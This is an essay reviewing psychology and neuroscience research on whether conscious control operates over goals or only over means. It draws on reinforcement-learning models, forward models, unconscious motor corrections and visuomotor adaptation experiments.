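# Whether conscious control operates over goals or only over the means of pursuing them

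## What it means to control a goal or the means to it

A person has conscious control when mental states they are aware of, such as an intention or a plan they could report, influence what they do. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers broadly agree that this influence is partial, because much of what goes into an action happens without the person noticing. They disagree about which part is conscious. Some think people consciously work out how to get what they already want, while others think people consciously set the aim and processes outside awareness carry it out.

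### Goals and means at different levels

A goal, as the term is used here, is a state of affairs that someone represents and organises their behaviour to bring about. A means is whatever they do, or aim at, for the sake of a further goal. The same thing can be both, as nearly every step is when a woman leaves her desk to fetch a cup of coffee. Taking a cup from the kitchen shelf is a means to filling it. It is also a goal, since she stretches out her arm and closes her fingers in order to have the cup in her hand. Filling the cup serves drinking the coffee, which serves staying awake, which serves finishing a piece of work by the evening.

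The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this order with a chain of questions, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Why is a man moving his arm up and down? He is pumping water. Why is he pumping water? He is replenishing the house's supply. The answers often redescribe the same action by what it is for, and asking "how?" instead of "why?" follows the chain in reverse. If the whys stop anywhere, they stop at a final end, which is something the person wants for its own sake.

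Control at one point in such a chain does not guarantee control at another. Gozli and Dolcini (2018) point out in *Reaching Into the Unknown* that someone telling a joke can have full command of the words and gestures and still not know whether the listeners will laugh. A taxi driver chooses every turn but not the destination. The woman fetching coffee may have deliberately decided to go to the kitchen, picked up the cup without thinking, and never decided to care about her work. The question of whether she consciously controls her goals therefore has no single answer and has to be asked separately at each level.

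However, talk of levels can mislead. In *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control* (2012), Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hierarchy that researchers tend to conflate. In a part–whole hierarchy, getting a glass of milk consists of walking to the fridge, opening it and grasping the carton. Getting the milk therefore cannot cause the walking, because nothing causes its own parts. In a causal hierarchy, the goal is separate from the walking and causes it. But lower levels also send feedback to higher ones, and when influence runs both ways, causation alone doesn't determine which level is higher. They propose ordering levels by how long they last, so the goal ranks higher because its representation stays stable while the movements serving it begin and end.

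There is also reason to doubt that the brain stores everyday tasks as hierarchies. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut imagine a waiter with three regular customers, who take one scoop of sugar, two scoops and none. If a single unit in his head stands for "add sugar", it cannot fit all three customers. If he has a separate unit for each, the model ignores how much the routines share. They instead trained an artificial neural network with no built-in hierarchy to make coffee, and its behaviour was still hierarchical. It is therefore safest to use "higher" and "lower" to describe what someone does for the sake of what, without assuming that the brain has matching levels.

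### Three senses of controlling a goal

Controlling a goal can mean choosing it. For example, a woman who wants to get coffee and answer an email decides which to do now. This is goal selection, and it can happen without any change in how much she likes coffee.

Controlling a goal can also mean changing how much an outcome is worth to oneself. If a drink made someone ill yesterday, it will attract her less today. This setting of an outcome's worth, called goal valuation, often happens without control, as it does here, since she did not decide to be put off. She would control it only if she could raise or lower the drink's worth to her herself.

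To control a goal in the most demanding sense, a person would have to change her final ends, that is, start or stop wanting something for its own sake.

The last two are easy to confuse. If her doctor tells her that coffee is raising her blood pressure, and she then wants it less, reasoning has lowered the worth of coffee to her, but only through her wish to be healthy, which has not changed. By contrast, a man who took up running to lose weight, but now loves it and would carry on even if his weight no longer mattered to him, has acquired a new final end. Whether anyone can do that on purpose, by thinking, is much harder to establish than whether people can choose between coffee and an email. An experiment in which people pick one of two drinks is evidence about selection but not, by itself, about final ends.

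### The means-only view and the goals-only view

On the means-only view, which has roots in Aristotle and Hume, conscious thought can find and choose means but cannot set what a person ultimately wants, because deliberation starts from wants it did not produce.

The goals-only view is that consciousness specifies the goal of an action and automatic systems determine how to achieve it. The woman thinks of having the cup in her hand, and her arm reaches it without her knowing how.

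Hommel (2017) clearly states the goals-only view in *Conscious and Unconscious Control of Spatial Action*. He uses "executive ignorance" to mean that people have conscious access to what they are trying to do but no insight into how this turns into movement. The explanation he favours goes back to Hermann Lotze and William James in the nineteenth century. In this account, people learn which movements produce which perceptible effects, and thinking of an effect later calls up the movement.

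The two views mostly concern different parts of the chain from final ends to movements, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The means-only view denies conscious control over final ends, while the goals-only view denies it over the details of movement. Steps in between, such as going to the kitchen or choosing the café over the machine, count as means on the first view and goals on the second, and both views can be compatible with conscious thought settling them.

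The two views combine naturally. Hommel holds the goals-only view about movement but comes close to the means-only view about where goals come from. He writes that people are commonly aware of the goal they are pursuing but commonly cannot say why they ended up with that goal and not another. They can say how a subgoal fits into a plan, as boiling water fits into making tea, and they can think up justifications for the goal afterwards.

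Neither view holds at every level. Choosing a means sets a goal for the levels below it, so a defender of the means-only view cannot say that conscious thought never sets goals. A defender of the goals-only view who said that consciousness never chooses means would have to explain why someone planning a route on a map is not consciously choosing means. Hommel does not make that claim. He grants that conscious experience usually accompanies the selection of new and complicated actions, though he doubts that the experience itself has any causal role. The remaining dispute is over how far up and down the levels conscious control extends.

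### Conscious, automatic and controlled

Here, a state is conscious if the person is aware of it and could report it. A process is automatic if it runs without the person intending it, attending to it or being able to report it. Psychologists long assumed that such features occur together. *Automaticity revisited* gives the usual list: an automatic process is unconscious, starts without intention, cannot be stopped once it has started, and needs no attention. The psychologists Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer have argued that these features need not all be present together. The woman walking to the kitchen supports their view, since she intends to walk and can stop whenever she likes, yet pays almost no attention to her feet. Calling her walking "automatic" can be confusing unless we say in which respect.

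*From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes a philosophical tradition that explains actions by their mental causes. In that tradition, control is the capacity to reach an end state through one's movements by acting as one wanted to act. This definition does not include awareness. A process can steer behaviour towards a goal, and correct it when it strays, whether or not the person notices the correction.

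*Everyday robotic action* (de Kleijn, Kachergis and Hommel, 2014) describes an experiment in which participants pointed at a visual target. On half of the trials, the target moved without warning during their first eye movement towards it. Participants pointed correctly at the new place, with no extra delay, and did not notice that the target had moved. The correction was controlled, since it kept the hand on course for the goal, but it was not conscious. Participants knew they were supposed to point at the target, so the result shows unconscious control of the means under a conscious goal.

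Older theories held that a person's goals and attention could control only conscious processes, an assumption that *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* describes as lacking direct empirical support. Gozli and Dolcini use "control" for an agent's awareness of how movements and outcomes are linked, which makes unconscious control impossible by definition. A wider usage that doesn't require awareness is more helpful here because it leaves the question open and allows for Shepherd's proposal, in *Conscious Control over Action* (2015), that conscious control is the part of control to which conscious states make a critical causal contribution.

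In the National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010), Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland make a stronger case for unconscious control. They note that practised people attend to the larger aim and to unexpected hazards while the intermediate steps happen automatically. They also note that thoughts of an interrupted task keep intruding until the person returns to it, which they take to mean that unconscious processes keep the goal at high priority. On their account, being in control means having the relevant brain circuits intact and the relevant neurochemicals within a workable range. This may be a reasonable test of whether a person is fit to govern their own behaviour, but it is less useful for finding out which process steered a particular action, or at what level. In their example of skill, the larger aim is still conscious, so the example supports unconscious control of means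 better than unconscious control of goals. The interrupted task is better evidence for unconscious control of goals, although there too the person has usually adopted the goal knowingly.

Awareness without control is more familiar. People notice their hiccups and their cravings, and noticing does not put them in charge of either.

### Reward functions, policies and two kinds of control

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward what to do, uses separate terms for things that people often run together when they talk about "wanting". The reward function is the rule for how good each outcome is, and the policy is the rule for what to do in each situation. The value of an action is the reward the agent can expect to follow from it, with later reward usually counting for less. Someone who discovers a quicker way to the coffee machine has changed her policy. If coffee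 stopped counting as good in itself, her reward function would have changed. The reward function is the closest equivalent here to a final end. In the standard set-up, learning improves the policy and does not change the reward function.

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes two ways an agent can assign values to its actions. Under model-free control, the agent stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result, without representing which situations the action leads to. Under model-based control, it keeps a model of which actions lead to which situations and what reward each situation offers, and uses this to work out the best course of action. In the paper's example, a commuter's partner has asked for toilet paper. The stored values favour the usual way home, but the commuter can use model-based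 control to plan a route past the shop.

The difference shows up in numbers. Suppose the office coffee has always been worth 10, so that 10 is its stored value, V. Then the milk goes off and a cup is worth nothing. After each cup, a model-free learner updates the stored value by a tenth of the gap between the reward it got, r, and the reward it expected:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

With r = 0, the value falls to 10 + 0.1(0 − 10) = 9 after one cup. Each further cup removes a tenth of what is left, so the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n cups and still about 3.5 after ten. If there is also tea, with a stored value of 6, and the learner always takes the drink with the higher value, it will drink five spoiled coffees, which lower the value of coffee to 5.9, before it switches to tea. A planner that has been told about the milk calculates that the machine now yields nothing and takes the tea immediately, but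 without that information it would take the first bad cup too.

Both of them end up drinking tea without any change in their reward function, which always assigned no value to spoiled coffee. This kind of planning, however flexible, is therefore no evidence against the means-only view.

Model-based control cannot be assumed to be conscious, because its definition does not mention awareness and the experiments that separate it from model-free control do not measure awareness directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against equating model-free control with habit. A model-free choice depends on a stored value, whereas a habit in the strict sense is a learned link from a situation to a response, with no value in it.

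In the best-known of these experiments, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised and Kool and colleagues review, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the other ship's usual planet. On arrival, the player picks an alien that may give treasure. If a ship makes the unusual trip and the player wins, a model-free learner will tend to take the same ship again because reward followed it, while a planner will tend to switch because the other ship is more likely to reach the planet where the player won. People's choices mix the two patterns. When participants also had to hold numbers in memory, the planning pattern almost disappeared. So planning draws on working memory, as deliberate thought does, but this does not show that the players were aware of a plan.

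The two kinds of control can also work together at different levels. A commuter may check the traffic reports out of habit before leaving work, and then use them to plan the best way home. An automatic process brings up the goal, and planning supplies the means. The woman who decides to have a coffee and lets her legs take her to the kitchen instead chooses the goal deliberately and carries it out automatically.

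## How a movement is carried out once its goal is set

When a woman reaches for a cup, her nervous system must turn the goal of holding it into contractions of many muscles and keep adjusting them while her arm moves. She could not say how she does this, and that ignorance is the main support for the view that conscious control operates only over goals. It therefore matters how the process works and whether a conscious intention can affect it once it has started.

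### From a goal to a muscle command

Shepherd sets out a general model that researchers broadly agree on. It begins with a goal, such as a hand closed around the cup. An inverse model works backward from the goal to a motor command that should achieve it. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy goes to a forward model, which predicts the resulting feedback: what the woman should see and feel as her arm moves.

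The system then makes three comparisons. It compares the goal with the actual feedback, and if her hand is heading left of the cup, the inverse model receives the error and changes the command. It compares the goal with the forward model's prediction, which can reveal an error before feedback arrives. It also compares the prediction with the feedback. If the cup is heavier than predicted, this error goes to the forward model, which predicts better next time.

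Prediction is useful because feedback is slow. A fast reach lasts only a few tenths of a second, and a system that relied on vision alone would be correcting a position the arm had already left. But predictions can be wrong too, so the system needs to combine them with feedback. Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, note that researchers have likened this to a Kalman filter, an engineering method that weights each source of information by its reliability. In the simplest case:

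estimate = prediction + K × (feedback − prediction), with K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_f²)

Here σₚ² and σ_f² are the variances of the errors in the prediction and in the feedback. Suppose the forward model predicts that the hand is 20 cm from the body, with a variance of 4, and vision indicates 22 cm, with a variance of 1. Then K is 0.8 and the estimate is 21.6 cm. If dim light raises the variance of vision to 4, K falls to 0.5 and the estimate to 21 cm. The brain seems to weight the senses in a similar way. Shepherd reports that vision often dominates the felt position of the hand, but that the felt position counts for more when people move the hand themselves or cannot see it well.

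Even a simple reach needs many of these loops, with separate goals for the shape of the hand, the strength of the grip and the balance of the body. In speech, the goals are sounds. People who lose their hearing late in life keep speaking normally for some time because their forward models still predict the sounds they no longer hear.

### Correcting only what threatens the goal

Optimal feedback control, a theory that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002, represents the goal of a movement as a cost function, which gives each possible movement a number that rises with error and effort. The controller responds to feedback in whatever way keeps the expected value of that number lowest. It therefore corrects deviations that threaten the goal and leaves the others alone, because correcting those would take effort without helping to reach the goal. A controller that planned a fixed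 path for the hand would instead correct every departure from it.

For example, suppose someone has to press on a plate with two fingers so that the forces add up to 10 units. The fingers currently press with forces f₁ and f₂, and the controller can change them by u₁ and u₂. Its cost is

(f₁ + f₂ + u₁ + u₂ − 10)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

where r says how much effort counts. Setting the derivatives with respect to u₁ and u₂ to zero gives the same correction for both fingers:

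u₁ = u₂ = −e / (2 + r), where e = f₁ + f₂ − 10

If one finger presses with 6 and the other with 4, e is zero and neither finger adjusts its force, whereas a controller that followed a plan of 5 and 5 would correct both. If the forces are 6 and 5, e is 1, and with r = 0.5 each finger eases off by 0.4, even the one that was pressing with exactly 5.

In a 2007 study by Jörn Diedrichsen, participants reached with both hands while a force pushed one hand off course. When each hand moved its own cursor, only the pushed hand corrected its movement, but when the hands moved one cursor together, both did. The force was the same in both cases, but the task changed what counted as an error and which hands could correct it.

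The theory also suggests that consciousness sets only part of the goal of a movement. The woman intends to hold the cup, but her movements also optimise a balance between effort and accuracy, and she has never decided how much extra effort a millimetre of accuracy is worth.

### Corrections that people do not notice

In the pointing experiment described earlier, people corrected for a target jump that they did not notice. Even when people notice a jump, their hand may respond first. *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes an experiment by Castiello and colleagues in which people became aware of a jump more than 200 milliseconds after their hand had begun to correct for it.

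In *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson's Disease*, Merritt, Seergobin and colleagues (2017) had fourteen people with Parkinson's disease and fourteen healthy people reach for a light that sometimes jumped by 3.5 or 7 cm during their first eye movement. A separate task, in which participants had to say which of two displays contained a jump, confirmed that they noticed the large jumps but not the small ones. Both groups corrected their reaches smoothly for both sizes, and the patients took no longer than when the light stayed still.

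An earlier study had found that patients with Parkinson's disease failed to correct their movements when they noticed the target jump. In that study, however, the target jumped when the hand began to move. Parkinson's disease delays the start of movements, so the patients had more time to prepare a movement to the target's original position. When Merritt and colleagues removed this difference, noticing the jump neither helped nor hindered correction. Awareness therefore seems to make no difference to this kind of correction.

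In 2000, neuroscientists in Lyon tested whether people could stop such a correction if they wanted to. Participants pointed quickly at a green dot, which on a fifth of trials jumped sideways just as the finger began to move. The researchers told one group of six to stop the movement whenever the dot jumped, and a second group to follow the dot. The first group still touched the dot's new position on 9% of the trials in which it jumped, and were frustrated with themselves. Nearly all of these corrections came in movements lasting between 200 and 300 milliseconds. In movements of up to about 240 milliseconds, the first group made corrections as often as the second. The instruction made a difference only in slower movements.

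The corrections were automatic in the sense that they occurred despite an intention to stop, but the participants who failed to stop knew what they had done. The corrections also depended on a change of position. In another version, a red dot and a green dot swapped colours instead of moving, so the green target was now somewhere else. People told to stop did so without being drawn to the new target, and people told to follow the green dot corrected only slowly. *Age effects on voluntary and automatic adjustments in anti-pointing tasks* therefore uses colour changes to measure voluntary adjustment without interference from the automatic kind.

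The Lyon experiment shows a limit on conscious control that is mainly a matter of time, since an intention to stop can succeed if it has about a quarter of a second to take effect. The movement also still served the participants' own goal, because the hand followed the dot they had knowingly set out to touch.

Fixing a typing mistake is more complicated than these small, simple corrections, since the typist has to stop, delete a letter, insert another and resume at the right place. Some theorists assumed that this must take conscious thought. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected 14,841 errors from people typing words they heard, with 1.8 seconds for each word. After each word, the typists said whether they had made a mistake. The researchers had stressed that a corrected mistake still counted. In the first of two studies, the typists reported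 no error on 19.2% of the trials in which they had used backspace.

In the second study, participants typed out "yes" or "no" so that they could not give the wrong answer by hitting the wrong key. They also answered a separate question about whether they had tried to correct anything. The share of unreported errors fell to 10.3%, and on 61% of those trials participants still denied having tried to correct anything, even when the question contained a hint.

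The typists may have been aware of the corrections they didn't report and then forgotten them. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgetting should have been most common in the middle of a word. Pinet and Nozari found that unreported corrections were, if anything, most common at the beginning and end, which makes forgetting a poor explanation. The typists also reported 825 corrections on trials without any backspace, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is still likely that people sometimes correct a word without knowing it, even though they know which word they are trying to type.

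### How much people know about their own movements

A person might fail to notice that a target has jumped and still know what her own hand is doing. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, tested this by having people draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen instead. On some trials, the computer turned the line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees, so people had to move their hand the other way to make the line appear to go straight ahead.

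They did so consistently, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. Over a 20 cm line, a deviation of 10 degrees would put the hand about 3.5 cm to one side. Nine of the participants got the direction wrong, and four got it right. In a second session, they showed the direction by drawing it with their eyes closed, and again did poorly. This makes it unlikely that they knew where their hand had gone and merely had trouble putting it into words.

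In an experiment described by Blakemore and colleagues, people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm stroke their right palm with a piece of foam. The experimenters secretly delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more the stroke tickled, presumably because the forward model's prediction no longer matched the touch and so cancelled less of it. The mismatch changed what people felt even though nobody noticed a delay.

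If awareness depended on which muscles were in use, people might be good at monitoring one part of the body and bad at monitoring another. Fasola and colleagues had people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick or by leaning with the whole body, while the computer bent the cursor's path by up to 30 degrees. Afterwards, participants said whether the cursor had shown their own movement. Their threshold, the angle at which they were equally likely to say yes or no, averaged 26.8 degrees for the hand and 22.0 for the body. People with a high threshold for one tended to have a high threshold for the other, with a correlation of 0.71.

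Reaching and leaning use very different muscles, so the correlation suggests that people monitor something more abstract, such as where the movement is heading. The correlation could also arise if some people were more inclined to say yes. Fasola and colleagues think this is unlikely, because people whose answers changed more sharply with the angle also had lower thresholds, as one would expect if the thresholds reflected perception.

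The angle at which people become aware of a discrepancy varies. Earlier studies of arm movements found that people accepted deviations as their own up to a threshold of 6.5 to 15 degrees, and *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* gives a threshold of 14.7 degrees for walking towards a target. A distracting second task tended to raise the threshold in walkers but to lower it in the comparison of hand and body, so attention does not affect this kind of awareness in a simple way.

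Other experiments suggest that people know more than their yes-or-no answers reveal. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people moved a cursor with a joystick, reported any deviation and rated their confidence in that report. The deviations averaged about 20 degrees, and people detected 67% of them. When they missed one, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed. Their confidence tracked the accuracy of their answers about as well when they denied a deviation as when they reported one.

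The participants also needed strong evidence before they would report a deviation, so on some "unaware" trials they may have suspected one but answered no. They relied on more than the screen, possibly on the movement of the hand itself. Pereira and colleagues calculated that someone using only the cursor's largest visible error would have detected 42% of the deviations.

*Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* cites two studies which found that players of a virtual skittles game had accurate representations of how fast they had moved and of their hand's angle when they released the ball. In *Action Evaluation Is Modulated Dominantly by Internal Sensorimotor Information*, a cue that people could not see changed the speed of their movements, and their ratings of how smooth the movements felt changed accordingly.

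So people are unaware of much, but not all, of how they move. The line-drawing experiment probably overstates how unaware they usually are, because the false line conflicted with the felt position of the hand, and people often rely on vision when the two conflict. Without such a conflict, people may have a rough idea of how they moved, though not of the motor commands that produced the movement.

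### Two visual pathways and patient DF

Vision can guide a hand correctly even when the person has not consciously seen what the hand responds to. To explain this, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale proposed that visual information takes two routes from the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movement.

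Their best-known evidence came from a woman known as DF, who could not recognise shapes by sight after carbon monoxide poisoning. When they showed her a slot at different angles, she could not turn a card in her hand to match its angle. But when she reached out to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly. She also opened her fingers to fit blocks whose widths she could not tell apart. Patients with damage to both parietal lobes can have the opposite problem. Hommel describes some who can judge the angle of a slot but cannot turn their hand to fit through it.

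In 2012, Thomas Schenk challenged the interpretation of DF's abilities. He used a mirror so that she saw a block in one place and reached for it in another. When there was nothing to touch where she reached, her grip no longer matched the width of the block she saw. Schenk concluded that she had been relying on touch to make up for her poor vision. Goodale, Milner and their colleagues then varied the width of the object she saw while keeping the width of the object she felt constant. Her grip again matched the width of the object she saw. Touching something may be necessary for normal grasping, but DF could not have used touch to judge the width in this test.

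The Lyon researchers also tested a 29-year-old woman, I.G., after a stroke had damaged the parietal region on both sides of her brain. She pointed accurately at still targets in the centre of her vision, could describe every jump, and stopped her hand as quickly as healthy people did. But she made none of the forbidden corrections, and when she had to follow the target, most of her corrections were slow. She said stopping was easier than changing direction, because to change direction she first had to work out which way the target had gone. Healthy participants generally found changing direction easier. Her injury had removed fast corrections but left much of her visual control of movement intact, so the claim that the dorsal stream controls action is too broad.

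Hommel also argues that the two pathways cannot be independent. If several objects are on a table, the dorsal stream cannot guide a grasp until a target has been chosen. Pointing at an object requires different visual information from picking it up, and people grasp an object differently depending on whether they plan to move it, throw it or bring it to their mouth. Even fast, unconscious guidance therefore depends on information about what the person plans to do.

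### Executive ignorance

People know little about their movements but still produce the right ones, probably because the brain stores a general plan with open slots. Current sensory information fills in details such as where the cup is and how wide it is, and Hommel suspects that people could not become aware of this filling-in even if they tried. He rejects the idea that the brain stores a list of muscle instructions for every action, because pointing alone would require a separate list for each target and starting posture, and someone who had learned to point at one place could not then point at another.

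According to ideomotor theory, which comes from Lotze and James, thinking of an effect calls up the movement that produces it. This explains how a person can use a motor plan without knowing what is in it. An infant first moves more or less at random, and an automatic process links each movement to what the infant then sees, hears or feels, so that either can call up the other.

In *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, Hommel (2019) concludes that people control the outcomes of their actions but not the processes that produce them. This makes executive ignorance, people's lack of knowledge about how they move their bodies, less puzzling, because if intentions work by representing outcomes, a person never needs to represent her muscles.

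Blakemore and colleagues similarly hold that people are aware of a movement's goal and predicted consequences, but not of the inverse model's computations or the commands it issues. People also seem unaware of the results of the comparisons as long as the movement succeeds, though the woman will notice if the cup slips.

These results support the goals-only view's claim that automatic processes work out the details of a movement. The evidence for its other claim, that consciousness specifies the goal, is weaker. The experimenters had told participants what to aim for, so the results cannot show that a goal has to be conscious, or that it is effective because it is conscious.

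### What intentions change lower down

An experiment that P. H. Hammond published in 1956 is evidence that a conscious goal influences how a movement unfolds as well as starting it, though the goals-only view might suggest otherwise. Hammond suddenly pulled on people's forearms after telling them either to resist the pull or to let go. The first reflex response in the muscle was the same either way. A second response, about a twentieth of a second after the pull, was strong when people meant to resist and largely disappeared when they meant to let go. This second response came much too soon to result from a decision made after the pull, so the intention must have changed the reflex in advance.

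Hommel describes a similar effect with coloured circles. Participants pressed a left key for one colour and a right key for the other, and the circles appeared on the left or right of a screen. When people already knew the rule, a circle on the left produced brain activity that prepared the left hand, even if its colour required the right. Circles shown before the experimenters had explained the rule produced no such activity. The response was automatic, but only in people who had prepared to respond. Hommel uses an old name for this, the "prepared reflex".

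Shepherd argues that intentions also change how people use feedback. Someone who wants to pronounce a sentence clearly listens to her own voice, while someone who wants to shock her listener with the same sentence watches the listener's face. His experimental evidence is less direct. In one study, each eye saw a different sphere, and people's perception switched between them. When people controlled the rotation of one sphere with a mouse, they saw that sphere for longer. This shows that acting on something can affect perception, but not that it changes how people correct a movement.

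In another study that Shepherd cites, people pressed a button that produced a sound. Their brains responded less to the sound when they pressed voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the finger press. Shepherd treats the intention as the only relevant difference. But the pulse also bypassed the ordinary preparation of the movement, and with it perhaps the copy of the command that the forward model needs. The weaker response could therefore be due to the conscious intention or to the unconscious preparation that normally comes with it.

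Brain damage can also weaken the influence of intentions. Blakemore and colleagues describe patients with an "anarchic hand", which reaches for nearby objects against their will. One woman found that her right hand had picked up a pencil and begun to scribble, and complained that it would not do what she wanted. On their account, everyone who sees an object is prompted to make movements suited to it, but the person's current intention normally suppresses those that do not fit it.

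People can even take deliberate control of a normally automatic detail, such as how their grip adjusts to an object's weight, by choosing to squeeze harder. Delevoye-Turrell and Bobineau (2012), in *Motor Consciousness during Intention-Based and Stimulus-Based Actions*, report that planning such a grip takes more attention than planning an ordinary one. In their own experiment, people lifted objects that varied in weight, or lifted a light one while imagining that it was heavier, and then tried to reproduce the force they had used. Counting backwards in sevens during the lift made them worse at this in both conditions. If the woman decides to grip her cup more tightly, the force she feels in her fingers becomes a goal itself, though she still could not say how strongly each muscle has to contract.

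## Choosing where to aim: deliberate strategy and unconscious adjustment

The corrections described so far happen during a single movement. People also correct their movements between attempts, when they have time to think. An archer whose arrows keep landing to the left can decide to aim further right. Her nervous system may also change how it turns an aim into a movement, without her deciding anything. Either change brings the arrows closer to the centre, so her score alone does not show how much of the improvement was deliberate.

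### The visuomotor rotation task

Researchers use the visuomotor rotation task to separate the two kinds of change. Participants reach for a target with a hand they cannot see, while a cursor on a screen shows where the hand is going. After they have practised, the computer rotates the cursor's path, often by 45 degrees counterclockwise. If they reach straight towards the target, the cursor now misses it by 45 degrees, so they have to reach 45 degrees clockwise of the target to hit it.

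People can adjust their reaches through explicit re-aiming, deliberately aiming somewhere other than the target. They can also adjust through implicit recalibration, an unconscious process driven by the gap between predicted and actual feedback. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, compare the result to an illusion in which someone thinks she is reaching straight ahead while her hand moves 20 degrees to the side.

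The most direct way to separate deliberate strategy from unconscious adjustment is to ask people where they are aiming. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, surrounded the target with numbered landmarks and had people say before each reach which number they would aim at. Subtracting the aim from the direction of the hand leaves the implicit part. If someone aims 17 degrees clockwise of the target and her hand goes 43 degrees clockwise, the implicit part is 26 degrees. The reported aims varied widely at first, and people changed them more often after a miss. The implicit part grew slowly and steadily. By the end it averaged 26 degrees in people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach, and 34 degrees in people who saw it throughout.

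Researchers can also switch off the rotation, hide the cursor and tell people to aim straight at the target. People then stop re-aiming, but recalibration persists, so their hands still veer to one side, an error called the aftereffect. In the two groups that reported their aims, the aftereffect was about 22 and 26 degrees. This was somewhat less than the estimate from subtraction, probably because recalibration fades during a pause and as people reach without feedback.

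Two further methods each isolate one process during learning. Recalibration needs feedback soon after the movement, so delaying the cursor by about a second largely removes recalibration but leaves re-aiming intact. *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback*, by Morehead, Taylor and colleagues, describes the second method, which removes re-aiming but leaves recalibration intact. The cursor always travels at the same angle to the target, wherever the hand goes. The experimenters explain this and tell participants to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target, so they have no reason to re-aim. Their hands still drift away from the target, in the opposite direction to the cursor, and *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* reports that they are unaware of the drift.

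### A correct strategy that stopped working

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, put the two processes in conflict. Eighteen people, in two groups, steered a cursor by turning the wrist. Eight circles surrounded the starting point, 45 degrees apart, and one was the target on each trial. The first group made two movements with an unannounced 45-degree rotation of the cursor's path, and missed by about 45 degrees both times. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next circle clockwise, which would cancel it exactly.

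The strategy worked immediately. But as people kept using it, the cursor drifted away from the target and towards the circle they were aiming at. They got worse at the task with practice, even though their strategy was correct and they knew why.

The experimenters then asked them to aim at the target itself, with the rotation still on. They missed by an average of 19 degrees, down from 45 at the start, so they had partly adapted to the rotation while using a strategy that should have made adaptation unnecessary. After the rotation ended, their aftereffect averaged 14.4 degrees, compared with 16.5 for the second group, which had practised with the rotation but no strategy. The two groups had also adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements.

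An aftereffect could also mean that people had trouble giving up the strategy. To check this, the first group aimed at the neighbouring circle without any rotation. When the experimenters told them to stop, they returned to normal within one movement. In interviews, all of them said they had been frustrated that they were missing the target by more and more. None had realised that the cursor was getting closer to the circle they were aiming at.

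Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute the drift to a mismatch between where the cursor is predicted to go and where it goes. When someone aims at the neighbouring circle, her forward model predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor hits the target instead, as she intended, but the feedback is 45 degrees from the prediction, and recalibration reduces that gap.

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, turned this explanation into a mathematical model. In a simplified version, let s be the person's aim, measured in degrees clockwise from the target, and let x be how far recalibration has turned her hand beyond that aim. The rotation takes away 45 degrees, so there are two errors:

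target error = cursor − target = s + x − 45

aiming error = cursor − aim = x − 45

The person is trying to keep the first at zero, but recalibration depends on the second, which does not contain s. Choosing a better aim therefore does nothing to stop it. If she keeps aiming at 45, the target error starts at zero and then equals x. With the rates of forgetting and learning that Taylor and Ivry estimated from their data, x changes after each reach as follows:

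x ← 0.991x + 0.012(45 − x)

The cursor would be about 5 degrees off target after ten reaches and 19 degrees off after 64. The error would level off near 26 degrees, where forgetting cancels out new learning.

Taylor and Ivry had people use the same strategy for 320 reaches, nearly four times as many as in the original experiment. Among ten people who could always see the neighbouring circles, the drift peaked at about 15 degrees after roughly 64 reaches and then reversed. By the end they were hitting the target again. Two of them recovered abruptly, as if they had picked a new aim, and the other eight recovered gradually. The group's aftereffect was 19 degrees, larger than the peak drift, which suggests that they changed their aim to make up for the recalibration but had no control over the recalibration itself, which continued.

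In a group that had no neighbouring circles to aim at, the drift peaked at only about 3 degrees. Taylor and Ivry think that the circle people aimed at stood in for the cursor's predicted position, and that without it the aiming error was too uncertain to have much effect.

### Serving the aim instead of the goal

In these experiments, people's goal was to hit the target, and they consciously chose to aim at the next circle as a means to it. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* describes such strategies as practical reasoning that leads to conscious intentions. But the aim was also a goal for the processes that carried out the movement, and recalibration brought the cursor closer to the aim and farther from the target.

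This is awkward for a simple version of the goals-only view, because the automatic system here kept people's movements in line with their immediate aim, not with the goal they would have named if asked. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* similarly assigns reaching the goal to explicit processes and carrying out the selected movement to implicit ones. Outside the laboratory, this arrangement rarely causes trouble, because people mostly aim at what they want to hit. If their muscles tire, recalibration keeps them accurate without their thinking about it.

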